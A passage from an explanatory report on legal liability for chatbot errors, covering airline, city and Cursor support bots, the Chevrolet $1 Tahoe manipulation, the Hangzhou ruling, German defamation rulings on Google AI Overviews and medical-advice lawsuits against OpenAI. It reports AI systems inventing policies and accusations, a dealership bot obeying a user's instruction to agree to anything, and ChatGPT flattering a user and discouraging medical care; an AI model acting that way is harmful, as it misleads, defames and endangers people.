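The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false answers. A landlord who did so by turning away a tenant with a voucher could face a complaint from that tenant, who never used the chatbot. The chatbot's answer would be a weak defence, because a mistake about the law does not normally excuse breaking it.

The landlord might then try to recover the money from the city with a claim like Moffatt's. The landlord could easily prove that the answer was false, but a duty of care would be harder to establish, since Rivers based Air Canada's duty on a commercial relationship and the city sold the landlord nothing. The two sides could also dispute whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer, because the city had described the chatbot as a source of official information but the page carried a warning about errors. Governments, unlike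 airlines, also often have legal protection from claims over wrong advice. The landlord would quite possibly bear the whole cost, even though the city was better placed to prevent the error.

### Cursor's invented login policy

A company can also lose customers when its chatbot misstates its rules. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI system. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, but Cursor had no such rule.

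The logouts came from a bug that Anysphere, the software's maker, had not yet diagnosed, so the support documents are very unlikely to have explained it. An honest reply would have been that support did not know the cause, but the chatbot gave a plausible reason instead.

The user's post spread quickly among programmers. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, described a wave of cancellations, while eWeek reported that some users threatened to cancel. Neither gave a number. Some customers were also angry that Anysphere had given an unlabelled chatbot a human name. Ars Technica (2025) quoted one who called this "clearly intended to be deceptive".

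Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said that users were free to work on several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report from The Register, adds that the company refunded the user who had reported the problem, fixed the bug and began to label AI replies to support emails. The cancellations did not stop investors from valuing the company far more highly. In April it was reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion, and in December Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, called it a $29 billion startup.

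### When a chatbot's promise binds the company

Chatbots run by Air Canada, New York City and Cursor misstated rules. A chatbot can also make an offer that the customer may want the company to honour.

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The AI Incident Database holds a news report of the exchange. A fully loaded Tahoe cost over $76,000, according to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*, and the dealership did not honour the deal. The exchange comes close to prompt injection because Bakke replaced the dealership's instructions with his own.

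Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that website. Its chief executive told Business Insider, in *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), that people had spent hours trying to make the chatbot misbehave and had mostly failed. The reporter looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused and kept to the subject of cars.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a less obvious prank, described in a February 2026 post on a British legal advice forum. A customer spent about an hour persuading a small shop's chatbot to offer a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.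 KOCPC's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026) mentions a threat of legal action, but no court ruling has followed, and the only source for the story is the anonymous forum post.

Two legal ideas help with cases like these. The first is apparent authority. Suppose a bicycle shop forbids its sales assistant to give discounts, but the assistant offers a customer 10% off. The assistant has no actual authority to do this. But the shop has put the assistant behind the counter, and a reasonable customer would assume that sales assistants may give small discounts, so the shop may have to honour the offer. Hinojosa argues that the same should apply to chatbots. The company chooses to use one and presents it as official customer service, while the customer cannot see which promises the company has authorised.

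Apparent authority has to come from what the company does. Chevrolet of Watsonville put a chatbot on its website, but Bakke supplied the words "legally binding offer", so they are not evidence that the dealership had authorised anything.

The second idea is obvious mistake. In English law and related systems, a buyer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally cannot hold the seller to it. Nobody believes that a dealership means to sell a new car for $1. An 80% discount is more plausible, since shops hold clearance sales and issue coupon codes. If the chatbot had offered it in reply to a simple question, the customer would have had a respectable case. But this customer had haggled for an hour and then seen the system reject the code, and both should have made the customer doubt that the shop had agreed.

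A month after that post, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, advised companies in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplied it. Companies that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The guidance does not decide the discount case, because a company does not have to keep every promise an employee makes.

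### The Hangzhou decision

A Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's promise of money. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, for 9,999 yuan. Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026), though some accounts imply that he was the applicant.

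The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court has not published the judgment, but 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in a legal newspaper from Zhejiang province, explains the reasoning. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to convey an offer of compensation and had never said it would be bound by the chatbot's output. Ordinary business practice also gave Liang no good reason to trust such a promise.

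Hinojosa would reject the first of these reasons as a general rule, because she argues that apparent authority does not require anyone to treat an AI as a person. Liang would probably have lost anyway, because companies give refunds and discounts but do not normally bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus.

Liang's remaining claim was that the false information was itself a wrong for which the company owed damages, so the court had to choose a standard of liability. Under strict liability, which often applies to defective products, a claimant needs to prove a defect and the harm it caused, however careful the maker was. Under fault-based liability, the claimant also has to show a lack of reasonable care. The court chose the fault-based standard. It reasoned that a chatbot is a service with no fixed purpose to test it against, that the provider has limited control over what the chatbot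 generates, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

The court then asked what reasonable care requires. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the same article that providers must prevent content that the law prohibits, but only have to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. The court was satisfied that this provider had done so by displaying warnings and using retrieval. Liang also failed to prove any loss, and the court found that the false information had not affected the decision about where to apply.

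Air Canada lost under a fault-based standard too, so the standard does not explain the different outcomes. Moffatt could show a loss in dollars, and Air Canada produced no evidence of care. The two chatbots also differed in the range of questions they answered. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons, explains that the Hangzhou court thought it unrealistic to check every answer of a chatbot that takes questions on any subject. An airline whose chatbot answers questions about its own refunds has far fewer answers to check and already knows the right ones.

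### Whether disclaimers help

Warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window helped the provider in Hangzhou. The court expected more where the stakes are high, including an immediate, explicit warning when a user asks about something that affects their safety or property. It also gave the provider credit for its technical measures, so the decision does not show that warnings alone would have been enough.

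No disclaimer came up in Moffatt's case. Rivers's view that customers need not check one part of a website against another would count against a company that hides a general warning in its terms of use. A clear warning beside the chatbot's answer could work better, because it would give the customer a reason to doubt that answer. McMillan's lawyers recommend disclaimers but caution that they may not fully protect a company. Hinojosa thinks courts should reject boilerplate disclaimers, because accepting them would let companies save money on customer service and leave customers to pay for the errors.

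From early on, New York City's MyCity page carried a small note that the chatbot might produce incorrect content, alongside a statement that it was trained to provide "official NYC Business information". After the first reports, the city added a more prominent warning against using the replies as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. By January 2026, users had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking anything. These measures may have strengthened the city's legal position, but the chatbot is of little use to business owners who have to check every answer elsewhere.

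To keep an AI agent's answers accurate, the British regulator's guidance recommends testing the agent before launch, having someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correcting it quickly when it gets something wrong. The guidance does not offer disclaimers as a remedy for wrong answers. It also tells companies to consider labelling the agent as AI if customers might take it for a person, as Cursor's customers did.

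## Google in Munich: false statements about people who never used the system

Someone falsely accused of fraud in a language model's output may not find out until customers stay away. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, saw the Air Canada chatbot's reply himself, kept a screenshot and could show what it had cost him. Defamation law and related rules protect people and companies against false statements about them. In 2025 and 2026, courts in Germany and the United States applied these rules to text from language models and reached quite different results.

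The most detailed of the German decisions concerns AI Overviews, summaries that Google's search engine places above its list of links. A language model writes them from web pages that the search finds. Google launched them across the United States in May 2024. Within days, people shared screenshots of overviews that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, admitted that some overviews had been odd or wrong, and said the company had since limited the use of satire and forum posts.

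Most people know not to eat glue, so that error did little harm. Few people know whether a particular publisher cheats its subscribers.

### How two publishers came to look like a scam

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The query was loaded, but Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the shop's name. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the business lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, ignored letters and kept changing its name. It ended with advice to be extremely careful. Six days later, another search produced a different overview, which added the claim that customers received unexpected invoices for "premium gold packages" after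 phone calls that many of them could not remember.

The publisher and a subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, asked the Munich Regional Court I for an injunction. The judgment, LG München I (2026), traces the error to a mix-up. The retrieved documents were real, but the model attached facts about one company to the name of another. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other businesses named in the overviews.

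The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the text changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

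### Why the court treated the text as Google's own statement

Under German law, a victim can demand that a *Störer*, someone who interferes with another person's rights, stop doing so. The victim does not have to prove fault. The law is stricter with a direct *Störer*, who causes the interference, than with an indirect one, who only contributes to it.

Courts have usually treated search engine operators as only indirectly responsible for the results they show. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that an operator has to act on a search result only after someone reports an obvious violation. It reasoned that nobody could check the whole web in advance and that the internet would be of little use without search engines. In 2013 it had also ruled that operators are liable for autocomplete suggestions only after being notified of a violation. Google argued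 that AI Overviews should be treated the same way because they merely display other people's information.

LG München I disagreed because the overview answered the question in its own words, used headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and contained claims that those pages did not make. The court also reasoned that Google had chosen to offer the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It thought that people could manage the flood of information on the web without AI Overviews, since ordinary links already serve that purpose.

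The argument that Google controls its overviews is weaker than it sounds, because Google cannot foresee each sentence its model will write. The court had a better answer to the objection that checking is impossible, which was that Google can compare an overview with its source pages, even if it cannot easily find out whether someone else's website is accurate. Anyone who had read the law firm's warning would have noticed that it was about a different company. Such a check would catch invented connections, but not false claims that an overview repeats faithfully from a web page.

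The court also pointed to a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy against Google either, because the error was clear only to someone who compared the text with its sources.

Google also defended the claims on the facts, pointing to online complaints from real customers about paid subscriptions that did not work, unjustified payment demands and poor service. The court replied that a party who makes a seriously damaging factual claim has to show that it is true, and that reviews by unknown users did not show this. It therefore treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case, but did not settle whether some of the complaints were justified.

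The phrase "dubious business practices" is closer to an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But the opinion rested on a nonexistent connection with other companies. The court also gave it less weight because it came from an algorithm rather than a person's conviction.

### Why checking the links was no defence

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated text. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a false statement does not become lawful because a reader could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview would also be much less useful if everyone had to verify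 it link by link.

Checking an overview is often harder than Google suggested. An analysis by the company Oumi for the New York Times, cited in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), found that overviews written with Gemini 3 were correct 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. A reader who finds no support in the linked sources therefore cannot conclude that the overview is wrong.

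In any case, reading an overview carefully protects the reader, not the company it describes. In the Air Canada and Hangzhou cases, it made sense to ask whether the user should have trusted the chatbot, because the user was also the one claiming a loss. The Munich publishers never asked Google's system anything. They could not click on the links for a potential subscriber, add a correction beneath the overview or tell who had seen it. A potential subscriber also has little reason to investigate, since another magazine is easy to find.

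For the same reason, a warning may help less here than in a dispute between a company and its customer. A reader who has been told that AI makes mistakes might still avoid a shop that the overview links to fraud. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a legal analysis of the ruling, recommends a prominent disclaimer at the top of each overview. It describes the existing one as small grey text at the end and notes that the judgment leaves unclear whether Google displayed it in January.

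### What the court ordered, and the appeal

On 28 May 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction prohibiting Google from repeating the claims about scams, the connections with the other companies, subscription traps, repeated payment demands, changes of name, blocked digital content and ignored enquiries. It also barred Google from repeating the claim about invoices after telephone calls, but that prohibition protected only the parent publisher. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of Google's managers for up to six months. The injunction also applies outside Germany. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings.

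The injunction was still necessary after the wording of the overviews changed, because Google had given no binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop making the claims and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

The court refused two requests. One concerned the claim that the publishers partnered with a debt-collection agency. Because such a partnership is not especially damaging to a company's reputation, the publishers had to prove the claim false, and did not. The other concerned a claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and used debt collection. The court found no such statement about the publishers in either overview, although the screenshot of the first ends with a warning about a "known scam" involving both. Google has to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal fees. Each publisher pays 10% of both the court costs and Google's legal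 fees.

A preliminary injunction gives quick protection but does not finally settle a dispute. The publishers supported their case with a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and full proceedings could examine the evidence again. Google told The Decoder in June that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews were accurate. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google later announced an appeal and argued that the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not about how AI Overviews work in general. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

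### Other German decisions

LG Berlin II (2026), issued four days after the Munich judgment, may support Google. A perfume company objected to overviews and AI Mode answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. AI Mode is a part of Google's search in which users can ask a model questions and follow up on its answers. The court rejected the claim because Google had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication. In the court's view, Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites had written.

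The two decisions treat AI-generated text differently, but they do not necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin court was deciding whether Google had "used" a trade mark in the specific sense of European law, not who is liable for a false accusation. The imitation sellers had also made the comparisons on their own websites, whereas the linked pages in the Munich case contained no accusations against the publishers.

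In September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich reasoning in a case about AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a doctor learned from a colleague that a search for the doctor's name and the word for "suspension" returned false claims. AI Mode had attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to the doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day. Google declined to act, then ignored or rejected a lawyer's warning. The court issued an injunction less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the error.

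The Aachen court thought Google could easily have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That is a poor test because models tend to agree with users, so a model might withdraw a true statement as readily as a false one. Comparing the statement with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, would be more reliable.

In September 2025, however, the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a claim by an association of doctors over an AI Overview about an operation. The court accepted that false AI text could unlawfully obstruct competition under certain conditions, but it did not consider this overview false when read as a whole, because the rest of the text corrected a clumsy sentence. *Lawsuit against Google AI*, published by heise online, connects such obstruction with the fear that fewer people will click through to companies' websites.

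Other courts have reached similar results under other laws. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno cites a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm decision based on unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give Germany's lower courts firmer guidance.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A court in the US state of Georgia took a different approach in May 2025. Two years earlier, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news website AmmoLand, had used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed the suit against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in from the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open the document. He tried again, and it summarised a completely different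 case, in which the foundation's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money.

Contrary to the summary, Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or chief financial officer and had nothing to do with the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for the text of the complaint, ChatGPT invented that too. Riehl doubted the story, found within about an hour and a half that it was untrue, and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

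Judge Tracie Cason decided for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- In context, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link, OpenAI warned users that the system could produce false information, and Riehl himself did not believe it.
- Walters had not shown fault. Offering a model that sometimes makes mistakes is not negligent in itself, and he had no evidence that OpenAI had fallen short of what a careful developer would do. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that a defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
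- He could not recover damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Disclaimers mattered in the Georgia case, but so did the rest of the context. One sceptical journalist read the claim about Walters and checked it, whereas the Munich overview could appear to anyone who accepted Google's suggested search. The Georgia decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that a general warning protects a company when many people read a false accusation and believe it. It also does not bind courts in other states.

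### Wolf River Electric and Robby Starbuck

The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, looks more like the one in Munich. The company sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it is seeking more than $110 million. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have evidence that people read the false claim and that it caused losses, which Walters lacked. By the end of 2025 no court had decided whether Google was liable.

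The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement shows that such a claim can give a plaintiff bargaining power, but no court ruled on whether Starbuck's was legally sound.

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, asking for at least $15 million. He alleged that its models had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes and had cited invented sources. Google asked the court in Delaware to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had not identified anyone whom the output had misled and that he had misused developer tools to induce hallucinations. The court had not ruled on the request by the end of 2025. Google's objection would be strong if the only reader was a person trying to provoke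 a false statement, but weaker if the same accusation also appeared in response to an honest question.

### What a claimant has to show

The German injunctions and the American claims for damages ask a court for different things, which accounts for much of the contrast.

| | Germany: an order to stop | Georgia: damages for defamation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It is about the claimant and violates the claimant's rights | It is about the claimant, damages their reputation and can reasonably pass for fact |
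| Truth | The defendant must support a seriously damaging factual claim | The claimant must show that the statement is false |
| Audience | The text is accessible to others | At least one other person received it |
| Fault | Not required | At least negligence, and actual malice for public figures |
| Loss | Not required | Required, unless the law presumes it |
| Future risk | The defendant may repeat the statement | Not required |

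Walters would have met the requirements on fault and loss more easily if he could have sought a German injunction. He might still have failed to show a risk of repetition, since OpenAI could have argued that an unusual conversation was unlikely to recur. If the Munich publishers claimed damages in Germany, they would need to prove fault and show that the overviews had cost them money. Such losses are difficult to show when a lost customer leaves no record.

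American courts rarely prohibit speech in advance, so a claimant in the United States usually has to seek damages. Someone who discovers a false accusation before it causes a measurable loss is therefore better placed in Germany.

### Would liability suppress useful summaries?

A company that is liable for every false accusation could make its model avoid all criticism. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* gives the example of someone who receives a suspicious email and asks Google whether it is a phishing attempt. A system that never writes anything negative about a company would be useless to that person. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, similarly warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage providers to moderate too strictly.

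The Munich order prohibits only specific claims about two companies, and Google remains free to describe real scams. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. It had also replaced the disputed text with an overview that distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, which was more useful to readers than no overview would have been.

The concern is more serious where the evidence is mixed. Suppose twenty customers write that a bicycle shop never answers its emails. They may be right, but Google has no practical way to prove it. If an overview stated their complaint as fact, Google would bear the burden of proof under the Munich approach. A cautious company might leave the complaints out, or it could write that several reviewers report unanswered emails and link to the reviews. Reporting the complaints this way would be less risky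 than stating them as fact, but not necessarily safe, because German law can also hold someone liable for spreading another person's false claim.

One compromise is to let Google publish summaries without checking every sentence beforehand, but require it to compare a claim with its sources after a complaint. LG München I considered such a rule but did not need to decide on it, because the publishers had complained twice. The court did reject the idea that Google should have to act only on obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this point may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is.

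The publishers in Munich and the doctor in Aachen would both have won under such a rule. But the rule protects only people who find out about the accusation, and the doctor found out because a colleague happened to search for the doctor's name. Overviews also change from one search to the next, so people who look up their own name and see nothing wrong cannot be sure an employer or customer will see the same text.

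## ChatGPT and medical questions: when users act on a bad answer

A wrong answer about symptoms can injure the person who asked. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He says that for weeks ChatGPT discouraged him from seeing a doctor, until a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking arteries in the lungs) nearly killed him on 13 July 2025.

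### What Winters alleges

According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, Winters fell ill in 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. They eventually diagnosed a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis. He began using ChatGPT with GPT-4o in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal. By March 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements.

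On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to cut a sermon short. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of his time in a recliner, because moving made him feel faint. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that regulate things like heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep resting. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. From the floor, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far away his chair was, and it explained how to get back to it.

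Later, ChatGPT suggested that his condition would count as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the embolism, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein. ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous".

Many of ChatGPT's replies used religious language, and one called Winters's breathing and stretching exercises "a form of worship". When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT praised him for choosing a path that most people did not understand.

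### What is established so far

No court has tested these allegations. Winters's lawyers chose the quoted messages from several hundred that he received. Hospital records should show whether he had the embolism and what his doctors thought of ChatGPT's diagnosis. According to one note that his lawyers quote, a doctor did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

It will be harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the injury. Winters's lawyers describe two ways it could have. The first is that weeks in the recliner caused the clots, which they say his doctors blamed on a lack of movement. The second is that ChatGPT's reassurance delayed a diagnosis. His doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, some clots may have formed before ChatGPT recommended the recliner, which would weaken the first explanation and strengthen the second. Winters says in *Pastor Seeks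 Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, that he had "serious symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks".

OpenAI could argue that severe dizziness would have kept him in a chair anyway, and that an emergency crew had also missed the danger. But the crew saw him once, on 8 June, while ChatGPT received reports of his symptoms for another five weeks.

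OpenAI has publicly replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It added that chatbots are not the only influence on people's medical decisions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. That is a fair point about Winters, who had already had years of frustrating appointments. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and invites users to upload their health records to it, so it can hardly call medical questions an unexpected use.

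Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and the unlicensed practice of medicine. One claim relies on a California law that forbids AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. His lawyers say the law took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism. He wants damages, and he wants OpenAI to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. The court has grouped the case with other suits against OpenAI, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026).

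News reports called this the first known case over medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, though an earlier lawsuit is similar. In that suit, the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The family alleges that ChatGPT first refused to discuss drug use with him, and that an updated model then began suggesting drugs and combinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

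In October 2026 another man, David Rosenthal of Washington State, sued over advice about his mental health. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, and that he was hospitalized soon afterward (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

### What happened when 1,298 people asked a model for help

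In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

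Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms described. They then answered two questions:

1. What kind of care do you need? The five options ran from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right answer.
2. Which medical conditions did you consider relevant? An answer was correct if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had compiled without knowing the intended answer.

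The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
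| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People given a model chose the right care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The first three rows of the table show where information was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants often left out information, including symptoms a doctor would have asked about. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people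 asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The second loss was at least as large. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. The participants' final lists were barely more accurate than these unsorted suggestions, with 38.7% of the conditions right. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

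The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These losses did not show up in the usual tests. On questions from medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

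The experiment included GPT-4o and a scenario about a pulmonary embolism, but it differed from Winters's situation. The participants were not ill or frightened, and they had a written description of the symptoms. They used the model for one short task, while Winters talked to it for a year. Real patients might take more care because more is at stake, or they might describe their symptoms less clearly because they are in pain.

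### Newer systems

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. In May 2026 the company announced GPT-5.5 Instant and reported 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, drawing on reviews of over 700,000 responses by more than 260 physicians, as ArentFox Schiff notes. Better answers should help, but the experiment gives reason to be cautious about how much. Llama 3 on its own named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases, which a more knowledgeable model could hardly have improved. The room for improvement was in asking about missing symptoms and making the most urgent possibility hard to overlook.

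In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested ChatGPT Health by examining only its answers. They wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical fields and varied details such as the patient's sex, race and barriers to care, which produced 960 responses. Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him* reports that the system generally handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well. But in an asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still recommended waiting.

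Overall, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. It was also much more likely to change its recommendation when a scenario contained false reassurance, for example from someone who played down the symptoms. In 10 of 14 scenarios about suicidal thoughts, it did not show a message directing users to crisis support. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so the 51.6% applies to the emergencies they chose, not to everything people ask ChatGPT Health.

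A language model has improved care where a professional made the decisions. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, published a study of software that checked clinicians' notes during appointments and warned them of possible errors. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Those clinicians could recognise a bad suggestion and examine the patient again, neither of which someone asking ChatGPT at home can usually do.

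Patients also report that chatbots have helped them find a correct diagnosis, and Bean and colleagues describe such accounts as common. These accounts warrant the same caution as accounts of harm, because people rarely publicise an answer that made no difference.

### Tessa: ordinary advice for the wrong people

An answer can also be dangerous without being false. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American non-profit, was closing its helpline and directing people to a chatbot named Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried it and received advice to cut calories and weigh herself every week. A doctor might give the same advice to a patient who needs to lose weight, but it can encourage the illness in someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within days of the complaints.

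Researchers had built Tessa with prewritten replies and tested that version in a trial with 700 women. The company that ran the software later added a feature that generated answers, so the association could no longer use the trial to predict how its chatbot would behave. Comparing the new answers with a general medical reference might not have exposed the problem either, because a reviewer would have needed to consider who was asking.

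### From answer to injury

A bad answer causes harm only if someone receives it, trusts it and acts on it, and nobody else steps in first. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Errors are the easiest step to study because researchers can put the same questions to a model many times. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a health product released in 2026 could still give unsafe advice about emergencies, but their results do not show how many real users received such advice.

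The evidence on trust is mixed. Participants in the Oxford experiment often failed to adopt a model's correct suggestions, and the same reluctance would protect people from wrong ones. But they used an unfamiliar chat window for only a few minutes. Winters's lawyers argue that his trust grew over months because ChatGPT remembered his illnesses and beliefs, imitated his way of speaking and agreed with him. OpenAI admitted that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made it too agreeable, but it withdrew the update within days, so the update alone cannot explain the conversations in June and July.

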